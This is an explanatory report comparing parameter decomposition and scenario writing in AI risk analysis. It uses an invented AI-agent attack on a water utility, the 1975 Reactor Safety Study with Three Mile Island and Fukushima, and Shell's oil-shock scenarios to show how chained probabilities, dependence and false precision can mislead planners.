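# Parameters and scenarios in AI risk analysis: when intermediate outcomes help planners and when they mislead them

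## Breaking a risk into variables or describing how it would happen

AI risk analysis studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments and AI developers use it to choose safeguards, often against events that have never happened. Because past records can't show how frequent such events will be, analysts use *intermediate outcomes*, which are states between the first causes and the final harm that someone can estimate, watch for or use to distinguish one possible future from another. Examples include an AI system's score on a test of hacking skill and a break-in that has not yet done any damage.

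Analysts commonly get from such states to a judgement about risk in one of two ways. The first is *decomposition*, splitting one hard estimate into several smaller ones and combining them. Each piece is a *risk parameter*, a variable with a value or a range that enters the calculation. The second is to write a *scenario*, a description of how events could unfold, with causes and consequences in order. Scenarios entered planning in the 1950s through Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to different outcomes, some of them desirable.

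Take an invented risk. Criminals use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to shut off a town's water and demand a ransom. Written as variables, the risk looks like this:

expected yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose 20 groups each make three attempts a year, and each success costs $5 million. The chance of success is the hardest part to estimate, so it is broken into five steps. The agent enters the utility's office network, crosses to the computers that run the pumps, and avoids being noticed by staff. Its commands then stop the pumps, and the staff cannot restart them by hand within a day. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the probability of all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 0.078. Sixty attempts a year would then lead to between four and five shut-offs and a loss of about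 $23 million.

The same risk can also be described as a story. In March a gang rents an AI agent and uses it to attack forty small water utilities. At one of them the agent finds a remote-access account that a pump contractor never closed. Through that account, it reaches the pump controls without going through the office network. An alarm sounds at two in the morning, but the night operator silences it because it has gone off for no reason every night that week. The pumps stop. The utility has hand-operated valves, but two have rusted shut, and the engineer who knew the order in which to open them retired in the autumn. The town has no water for three days, and the hospital starts moving patients out on the second day.

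The story gives no probabilities, but it includes a route that skips the first of the five steps and a kind of harm (the hospital) that was left out of the $5 million figure.

### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

The most widely used definition of risk has room for both versions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it happens. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

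R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

This definition therefore starts with a scenario and then attaches numbers to it. Paté-Cornell (2025) still uses it in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply and extend it to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with managing AI risk, and they define risk modelling as scenario building plus risk estimation. In their view, estimates give an incomplete picture without scenarios, and weighing real trade-offs requires estimates as well as scenarios.

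Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 million both multiply out to $100,000, yet a town might pay the first loss from its reserves and go bankrupt over the second. They instead plot a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. To build it, the analyst ranks the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what many repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. Because the analyst is unsure where the curve lies, they draw a family of curves, so that a planner can be, say, 90% confident that losses above some level occur no more often than a stated frequency. The $23 million in the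 water example is only the average over these scenarios and curves.

They also pointed out that the scenarios in such a list are categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, nobody could put a useful probability on the story about the town, with that gang, that month and those two valves, but an analyst could put one on the category "remote shut-off lasting more than a day".

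No list of categories is complete, because there may always be a scenario that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick therefore added one more category, "other", and asked what probability the evidence supports for it. The evidence is that no such scenario has happened so far, and Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in) can be used to calculate how much that should count. This works better for power plants than for AI. Years of operation at similar plants are decent evidence against surprises, but an AI model released last month has almost no such record, and its successor will differ from it.

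Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, called finding scenarios partly science and largely art. An analyst can start from a first event and draw the branches that may follow (an event tree), or start from the failure and work back to its possible causes (a fault tree). Kaplan added the option of starting from a "middle state", or intermediate outcome, and drawing a tree in both directions.

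### Three jobs for an intermediate outcome

Planners can use an intermediate outcome as a factor to multiply, a label for sorting futures, or a warning sign that triggers action. This division is the report's own. An example of an intermediate outcome is that an AI agent can get from the office network to the pump controls without human help.

As a factor, it is the second 0.6 in the chain, and the result depends on whether 0.6 is right. It needs no probability if the planner uses it only as a label, sorting futures into those where agents can do this and those where they cannot, and checking whether a policy works in both. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, uses "scenario" largely in this sense, as a combination of parameters set to particular values. One of its examples crosses three arrival times for artificial general intelligence with three levels of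 difficulty in making it safe, which yields nine futures. The combinations matter because someone who prefers late arrival to early, and easy safety to hard, might still want early arrival if safety turned out to be easy. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield in which the chosen variables allowed 486 combinations, so they examined the variables mostly one at a time, which loses those joint effects.

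The same state can also serve as a warning sign. When a test first shows an agent crossing between the two networks, utilities cut the link between them. AI developers' *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, work the same way. A warning sign has to be visible and come early enough for somebody to act.

An outcome that suits one purpose may not suit another. "The pumps have stopped" is a good factor but useless as a warning. Test scores are poor factors, though they can help as warnings. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, a proxy for the source of danger, and not a measure of harm. A score of 70% on a hacking test does not mean that the agent has a 0.7 chance of reaching the pumps of a real utility.

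### What happens when the steps are multiplied

Of the three jobs, multiplication is the most sensitive to small errors. If the true chance of every step is 0.48 instead of 0.6, a fifth lower, the product falls from 0.078 to 0.025. If it is 0.75, a quarter higher, the product rises to 0.237. That is a ninefold range, from $8 million a year to $71 million, and two sensible people could hardly settle the underlying differences in each step by argument. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but the same analyst usually supplies all five numbers, so the errors could realistically all lean the same way.

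Ignoring dependence between steps can distort an estimate just as much, even when the probability of each step is correct. Suppose water utilities are equally likely to be careless or careful about maintaining their systems, and nobody knows which. Each of the five steps has a probability of 0.9 if they are careless and 0.3 if they are careful, so the average for each step is 0.6. Multiplying the five averages gives about 0.08. But the probability of all five steps happening is 0.59 if the utilities are careless and 0.002 if they are careful, which averages to about 0.30, nearly four times as high.

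The correct method makes each step's probability conditional on the steps before it. For three steps, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and longer chains follow the same pattern. Entry to the office network was three times as likely in the careless world as in the careful one, so once the agent has entered, the careless world is three times as likely to be the real one. The chance of the second step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, and each further success makes the careless world more likely.

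| Step | Chance taken alone | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the office network | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent crosses to the pump controls | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Staff fail to notice in time | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Commands stop the pumps | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Staff cannot restart by hand within a day | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.078 | 0.296 |

Dependence can also make the plain product too high. If utilities pay for hand valves out of their network security budgets, the ones that are easiest to break into are also the easiest to restart.

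Even 0.296 describes neither world. With sixty attempts a year, one world would have 35 shut-offs annually and the other roughly one every seven years. A planner would do better to send inspectors to a few dozen utilities than to collect more estimates. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. In their phishing example, attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a model that treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution understates the chance of an eventual breach.

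A well-known forecast shows how hard it is to estimate the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets stood at 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a web article about an error that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised under that name, attributes the gap mainly to a failure to imagine what one would believe after seeing Trump pass the first four stages. The comparison is imperfect, since the markets also reflected seven months of other news. The article adds that a stage may turn out to be unnecessary. Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage,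 so the convention fight that was to be the sixth never took place. It also warns that people gravitate to middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push almost any estimate towards zero by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason like this at all. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, disagreed. Yudkowsky had singled out jefftk's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Jefftk replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one serious route to revival. He conceded that it is really hard to reason as if one had already watched several surprising things happen. In favour of the method, he cited the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people get through each step of a process and multiplies the shares. The example is fair, but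 a business can usually check its estimates against past customers, and someone estimating a new AI risk cannot.

Simply adding more routes is not a safe way to correct for missing ones either. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, argues that listing alternatives can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Ten routes to the pumps, each with a 5% chance of being open, add up to 50% if no two can be open at once. But if all ten depend on the same unpatched program, so that they are either all open or all closed, the chance that any of them is open is still 5%.

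### False precision

*False precision* means stating a result more exactly than the evidence and the structure of the model allow. Reporting the water risk as $23.3 million a year would be a clear example. Refining the estimate for each step to 0.612 or 0.597 would not help, because the error comes from treating the steps as unrelated.

Finer steps do not help either. If an analyst splits each of the five steps in two, the ten new probabilities should average about 0.775 to keep the total probability the same. Rounding them all down to 0.7 gives a total of 0.028, while rounding them all up to 0.8 gives 0.107.

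A better remedy is to replace single numbers with ranges. *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (Kaplan, 1981) argued that analysts should calculate with probability distributions throughout, because parameter values are almost always uncertain. But ranges don't correct a model that leaves out a shared cause. If the analyst draws a range around each 0.6 and treats the five ranges as independent, the average of the product stays at 0.078, however wide the ranges are. Only a model that includes the shared cause gives 0.296.

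### What each approach gives a planner, and what it hides

Breaking a risk into variables helps a planner compare remedies and decide what to research. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) recommend splitting AI risks into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer), because each part allows a different kind of remedy. Nobody can stop a volcano, but a government can refuse building permits near it or put up shelters. Variables also help a planner see where better information would be most useful. If the risk is estimated by multiplying factors together, a 10% error in any factor changes the result by 10%, so the most important variable is the one with the widest proportional range. For example, if there could be anywhere from 5 to 50 gangs, while the loss per success is between $4 million and $6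 million, it is more useful to research the number of gangs.

A planner can also work backwards from the cost of a precaution to the probability that would justify it. Suppose that standby pumps would prevent all these losses and cost $10 million a year. They would pay for themselves if an attempt had more than a 0.033 chance of success. The estimates 0.078, 0.237 and 0.296 are above that threshold, and only 0.025 is below it. If the values of the other variables are accurate, the utilities could probably order the pumps without settling which estimate is right.

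Risk formulas that multiply variables are especially poor at representing people who react. US planners have ranked terrorist threats to infrastructure by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) describes the limits of this practice, and *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a worked example. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and an undefended success kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths if it succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000 for either plan. If the attacker picks the plan with better odds, guarding B saves 540,000 lives on average and splitting the defence saves 480,000. But if he can find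 out beforehand whether B will work, he switches to A whenever it won't, and splitting the defence saves 576,000 lives on average while guarding B still saves 540,000. The success probabilities are the same in both cases, so the formula, which has no term for what the attacker can learn, misses the change in the best defence.

Stories are much better than variables at showing how events unfold and which decisions could change them. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes how writing a scenario makes an analyst deal with details and dynamics that are easy to avoid in the abstract, and find the branching points that depend on critical choices. In the water story, those choices are whether to close the contractor's account, fix the false alarm, and test the valves. The order of events also matters, because fixing the alarm helps only if it sounds before the pumps stop.

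Scenarios can leave planners unprepared for anything else, since they "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on", in the Hudson Institute's words. A utility board that has read about the forgotten account will close its contractors' accounts, but may never consider that a bribed night operator could stop the pumps without any AI agent. The institute also defends unrealistic scenarios on the ground that they are not predictions, which is reasonable but gives a planner no way to tell how much to spend on any of them. Added detail can also mislead, because it can make a story more convincing to readers even though it can only lower the story's probability (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy).

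## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In the mid-1970s American officials faced a real version of the water-utility problem. About 50 large nuclear power plants were operating, with a combined record of some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and no core in a plant of this type had melted. Congress had to decide whether to renew a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, and the best available figure for the risk was a guess. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had warned in 1957 that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know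 the exact figure.

In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a better estimate. His team took three years and spent about $4 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which presents the team's results, is usually called by its report number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team reasoned that a large amount of radioactivity could escape only if the fuel melted. So they first estimated how often a reactor's core would melt, then how much radioactivity would get out, and then where the wind would carry it and how many people lived there. For the last stages, they multiplied the probabilities of each release size, weather type and exposed population, in about 140,000 combinations. Core melt is the intermediate outcome in this chain, and the part that regulators went on to use.

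### One accident, branch by branch

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat. One of the study's leading sequences therefore begins with a power cut. The event tree then branches according to whether each successive safety system works. The table follows the path on which everything goes wrong at a pressurised water reactor, one of the two types in the study.

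| Branch | Chance at this branch | Frequency so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 a year | 0.2 |
| The backup feedwater system fails too | 0.00015 | 30 in a million |
| Grid power stays off for more than about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 6 in a million |
| Power returns too late to run the containment's safety systems | 0.5 | 3 in a million |
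| Pressure bursts the containment building | 0.6 | about 2 in a million |

The normal cooling system cannot run without grid power, so the Reactor Safety Study treated its failure as certain once that power was lost, instead of multiplying by another small probability. The table therefore has no separate row for it.

The team used a fault tree to calculate the 0.00015 because whole safety systems had rarely failed. A simpler tree in the same report shows the method. Its top event is the loss of electric power to the safety equipment, which needs alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either current causes the top event, so an OR gate joins the two losses. If each loss has a probability of 0.001, the probability of the top event is very nearly 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from on-site diesel generators, and it is lost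 only if both fail, so an AND gate joins those two failures and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The team kept breaking failures down until they reached ones that somebody had counted, such as a pump that doesn't start. Most of these counts came from other industries, including fossil-fuel power stations and chemical works, and the failure rates were generally uncertain across a range spanning a factor of 10 or 100.

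With grid power available, the backup feedwater system has about a 0.00004 probability of failing. It is nearly four times as likely to fail in a power cut, largely because its electric pumps then depend on the diesel generators, and two reactors at this plant shared one of those generators. An analyst who used the lower figure would have estimated the frequency of melting by this route at 1.6 in a million instead of 6 in a million.

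After adding up the sequences, Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an error factor of 5, giving a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. For 100 reactors, the central estimate means a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. At the pressurised water reactor, pipe breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed most, about 20 melts per million reactor-years, compared with about 3 for breaks wider than six inches.

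The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 3,300 people at about one in a billion per reactor-year. That was about a thousandth of what experts had guessed in 1957 for an accident of similar size. The two figures cover different reactors and assumptions, but the gap gives an idea of how much the study team claimed to know from its new method.

### The Lewis review and the regulator's answer

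In response to strong criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1977 to lead an outside review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the study's combination of event trees and fault trees sound. They could not tell whether its estimate for core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the estimate's error range was too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

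One of their complaints was about dependent failures. For the boiling water reactor, the study's other reactor type, Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred makes the other two rods fail as well, the chance is one in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." A plain average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

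The width of the error range also affects the central estimate. WASH-1400 mostly gives medians, values as likely to be too low as too high. In the lopsided (log-normal) distributions the team used, the average is higher than the median, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. If 90% of the probability lies within a factor of 5 of the median, the average is 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 50, the average is 17 times the median, so a median of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years implies an average of about one in 1,200.

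The nuclear industry disagreed with Lewis about the likely direction of the error but largely agreed about its range. Science Applications, a contractor that had worked on the original study, prepared *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared his findings with earlier critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute. It concluded that the original study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

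Another problem was accidents that nobody had put in the fault trees. A 1978 psychology experiment suggested that people barely notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, electrical cables caught fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Rasmussen's team had judged that such fires were unlikely to cause a large release, partly because design rules kept equipment and cables apart. They checked this against the real fire and estimated that fires could cause melts about 20% as often as all other causes combined. Lewis and colleagues remained unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added so little. They also reported that some of them had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that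 melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

Little of this was clear from the summary, which compared 100 reactors with meteorites and found them equally likely to kill 1,000 people. The comparison counted only early deaths. A later table estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the summary was by far the most widely read part of the study, and said that it played down both the consequences and the uncertainty. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

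The commission largely accepted the criticism. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement on 18 January in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs and rank accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would now receive the Lewis report with it.

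Keeping the ranking and dropping the total was a sensible compromise, because an error that affects every sequence equally doesn't change their order. But errors can also be concentrated in one branch, as with the control rods, so the ranking still needed checking.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away as if through a small broken pipe. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, which were working. About half the core melted, but very little radioactivity escaped.

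WASH-1400 had attributed a large share of the risk to small breaks and *transients* (upsets that force a shutdown, such as this loss of feedwater), and had named human error as an important contributor. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the commission's research nor its regulation reflected those findings. The accident combined a transient, a small break and human error, so a planner who had used the study only to decide which problems to examine would have examined the right ones.

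The study had put much less stress on operators who turn down a working safety system because they misunderstand what is happening. The human error in its large-break sequence, for example, is a failure to realign the cooling system at the proper time. This is a missed step in a written procedure, so an analyst can give it a failure rate, much as for a valve. Lewis and colleagues had even listed human adaptability among the reasons why the study might be too pessimistic, because the staff at Browns Ferry had improvised well, but at Three Mile Island human judgement made the accident worse.

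One accident is weak evidence about the study's headline melt rate. Over 500 reactor-years, roughly the experience at the time, a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year gives a 2.5% chance of at least one melt, while one in 4,000, the top of the study's range, gives 12%. The accident was therefore about five times as likely under the higher rate. It also showed that the study had overstated the risk in another respect, because Rasmussen's team had assumed that the containment would eventually fail after any melt, and at Three Mile Island it held.

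### Core damage as a stand-in for public harm

In 1986 the commission set safety goals that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. The added deaths would be too few to detect in death records, so regulators use two substitute measures. *Core damage frequency* is how often an accident would seriously damage the fuel, with a benchmark of once per 10,000 reactor-years. *Large early release frequency* is how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape before people nearby could evacuate, with a benchmark of once per 100,000 reactor-years.

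WASH-1400 put an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident at about one in 1,600. The goal limits the risk from a plant to 0.1% of that, or about one in 1.6 million. If a plant has one large early release per 100,000 reactor-years, the second benchmark, it meets the goal as long as each neighbour's chance of being killed when a release happens is below about one in 16.

Core damage works as a stand-in mainly because a large release is very unlikely without it. The Reactor Safety Study found that accidental releases from spent fuel stored on site were unlikely and comparatively small. But it estimated that most core melts would do the public little harm. Only about one in 150 would quickly kill ten or more people, and the most likely number of deaths was below one. A regulator who tracks core damage is therefore tracking an event that should happen much more often than a disaster, and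 earlier in the sequence.

Ranking accidents by how often they melt the core can put them in the wrong order, so regulators also need to know how often large releases would occur. At the pressurised water reactor in the study, two valves separated the high-pressure cooling system from low-pressure pipes that led outside the containment. If both valves failed, the pipes would almost certainly burst and radioactivity would have a direct path to the open air. This failure accounted for about 4 melts per million reactor-years, less than a tenth of the total, but it dominated the chance of the largest releases. Testing each valve monthly would make the joint failure about 20 times less likely. Plants with this weakness had dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review, which is probably the clearest benefit of the study.

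The other advantage is that engineers can count near misses. In *precursor analysis*, they put a real event into the event tree, mark the parts that failed, and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency cooling pump that had been broken for some time before staff noticed. In the sequence above, the chance of core damage for a power cut in which the backup feedwater works is 0.00015 × 0.2, or 30 in a million. Now suppose there was no power cut, but inspectors find that the feedwater system could not have worked at any time in the past month. The chance of a power cut of more than an hour in that month was 0.2/12 × 0.2, so the chance of core damage was about one in 300. The commission's staff treat any event with a chance above one in a million as a precursor.

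Lewis and colleagues reported an early calculation of this kind. During a test in Germany, staff found that the emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor did not work. This was the only such case in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks on average before anyone noticed. The system would therefore be unavailable about 0.006% of the time, four to five times the study's estimate. The failed test harmed nobody, and it gave the regulator a reason to correct one branch of the tree.

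Plants differ, so each needs its own trees. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft update covering five plants and then asked for a peer review, which suggests it had taken that part of Lewis's advice.

### Fukushima and the observed rate of core damage

Precursor analysis uses the same trees as the original estimate, so it underestimates how close a near miss came to a core melt if the trees omit the path from one to the other. This is a particular problem with *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several systems that the analyst has treated as independent.

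On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded diesel generators and electrical switchgear, and the cores of all three reactors that had been running melted. The accident began with the same branch as the sequence in the table, where the later branches bring the frequency down from one power cut in five years to 6 melts in a million years. At Fukushima those branches barely reduced the frequency, because the water both knocked out the backup supply and made it impossible to restore power within an hour. If a wave high enough to do this came once in a thousand years, melts from this cause alone would be more than 150 times as frequent as the table's figure.

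Rasmussen's team had considered floods and tidal waves, and expected them to add little to the risk at American plants. But readers can't tell from the term "core damage frequency" which causes an analyst has included. EDF Energy, which runs nuclear plants in Britain, reports core damage frequency per reactor-year in a safety report chapter that covers only internal events. A reader who took such a figure for the total would overlook the risk of flooding from the sea. Counting per reactor also obscures the chance that several reactors on one site melt together, when the same staff and equipment have to deal with all of them.

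By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and each of the three Fukushima reactors gives one severely damaged core per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate in WASH-1400 and outside its stated range. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives one per 4,800 or so, just inside the range, but leaves out the dependence between reactors that made Fukushima so bad. Chernobyl was also a very different design from the reactors Rasmussen's team had studied, and the team had warned against applying its figure to later plants.

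The American record is a more direct test of the Reactor Safety Study's prediction, with one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 18%. The record therefore doesn't refute the 1975 figure, though it fits a rate of one in 4,000 better. Decades of operation have not produced enough accidents to distinguish between the two rates.

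### Why reactors suit this method

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such probabilities with engineering judgement, and core damage frequency is still used even though the study's overall risk estimate was discredited. Much of the reason is that almost all of a reactor's dangerous material sits in one place, behind a few barriers, and the physics of heat limits how it can get out. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant fails, but cannot yet do so for general-purpose AI systems. Even for reactors, the estimates were weakest where failures were hardest to bound, which was for floods at the sea wall and operators' actions in the control room.

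Reactors also use pumps, valves and diesel generators that do similar work in other industries, so Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates from those industries long before reactors had produced enough failure data. Equipment failures, unlike attacks, are not deliberately timed, and the team left sabotage out of the calculation.

Finally, a plant's parts fail far more often than the plant itself. US operators must report significant failures to the regulator, and they test safety equipment regularly. When a diesel generator fails to start in a routine test, engineers can use that failure to revise the estimate, even though the grid was working and the core was never in danger.

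## Scenarios for oil, climate and solar power

Oil companies in the early 1970s worried most about how governments in oil-producing countries would behave, and unlike Rasmussen's team, they had no failure records to draw on. A new refinery took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay for itself, so managers' decisions in 1973 depended on conditions in the late 1980s. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell began writing scenarios for the company's managers in 1971, and climate researchers have written their own since about 1990. Many of these scenarios can now be compared with what happened.

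### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Shell already had a forecasting system that looked six years ahead. Pierre Wack, the French economist who led much of its scenario work in the 1970s, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail when conditions change enough to make a company's whole strategy obsolete.

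Wack's first attempt at an alternative, for Shell's French company, combined two obvious unknowns. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might or might not open its oil market. This gave four futures, each with an obvious strategy that conflicted with the others, and managers could do little with them. Wack decided that he first had to work out which of the apparent uncertainties were real.

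Wack gave the example of a flood. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people can predict that the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. Wack used the term *predetermined elements* for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. The *critical uncertainties* are the remaining questions that matter to a decision and that nobody can settle in advance.

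Wack's team treated it as predetermined that demand for oil imports was growing by a larger amount each year, that spare production capacity was about to run out, and that only the Middle East could fill the gap. The team then asked what each producing country's government would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the late 1970s, which gave its government a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but its government could not usefully spend the income from the 20 million barrels a day that the oil companies hoped it would produce by 1985. A steep price rise followed from these facts. The critical uncertainties were its date, its size and how the consuming countries would respond.

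In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the A family, supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The scenarios in this family differed in how companies and governments responded. The B family was for managers who expected business as usual, and set out what would have to be true for them to be right. One version, which the team called "three miracles", required huge oil finds in every region, producers willing to pump as much as customers wanted, and years without a war or an accident, because there would be no spare capacity to cover one.

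Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each oil province. Wack gives no combined figure, but if there were three provinces and the finds were independent, the chance of finding enough in all three would be under 3%. Although the team distrusted forecasts, it multiplied probabilities when this helped rule out a scenario.

Managers enjoyed the presentations, but some months later Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that his team should have aimed to change managers' mental picture of the business. Managers choose among the actions that make sense within that picture, so even a well-argued document won't affect their decisions if it leaves the picture the same.

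For 1973 the team dropped the B family and made the disruption part of the standard outlook. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. Wack later thought the six scenarios of 1972 had been far too many. In the sequel to his article, he recalled telling another futurist that their set of six was beautifully written but impenetrable.

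### Whether the scenarios improved Shell's decisions

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut off some customers, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Forty years later, Shell (2013) still claimed that the crisis had shocked the world economy but not the company.

The scenarios were right about the direction of the change and off by about two years on the date, but they were much less accurate on price. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. The official price of Gulf crude reached $11.65 a year later.

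Part of Wack's explanation is also in doubt. Darmstadter (2013), in *Recalling the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*, attributes the price rise mainly to underlying supply and demand, and considers the evidence for deliberate production cuts weak. This supports Wack's view that the market was tight, but not his view that producers would hold oil back to protect their own interests.

A planner would care more about whether Shell made better decisions. According to the introduction to Wack's article, in 1981, while other companies were stockpiling oil after the Iran–Iraq war broke out, Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. Jefferson recalls using a scenario called "Hard Times" that year to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion. In his experience, the scenarios mostly helped by curbing unjustified enthusiasm for investment.

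They could also encourage it. One of the 1971 scenarios described rapid growth in coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of a company that was developing a new type of reactor. In 1981 it sold its share back, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Shell's head of planning later said that the scenario team's work had led directly to the investments in coal and nuclear power.

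Jefferson adds that he had suspected since 1976 that the Shah would fall, but that Wack and his co-leader Ted Newland paid too little attention to the risk of upheaval in Iran, which set off the next oil shock in 1979. Jefferson's account needs some discounting because he is describing his own successes and his colleagues' mistakes several decades later, though Wack's account has the same weakness.

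None of these stories includes a similar company that had the same information as Shell but did not write scenarios, so we cannot tell whether the scenarios helped. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that other oil companies also warned governments of coming shortages, so Shell was not the only one to foresee them. Shell may also have coped well for other reasons. Wack himself says it was more decentralised than its rivals before the crisis, which would have helped its national companies adjust quickly even without scenarios.

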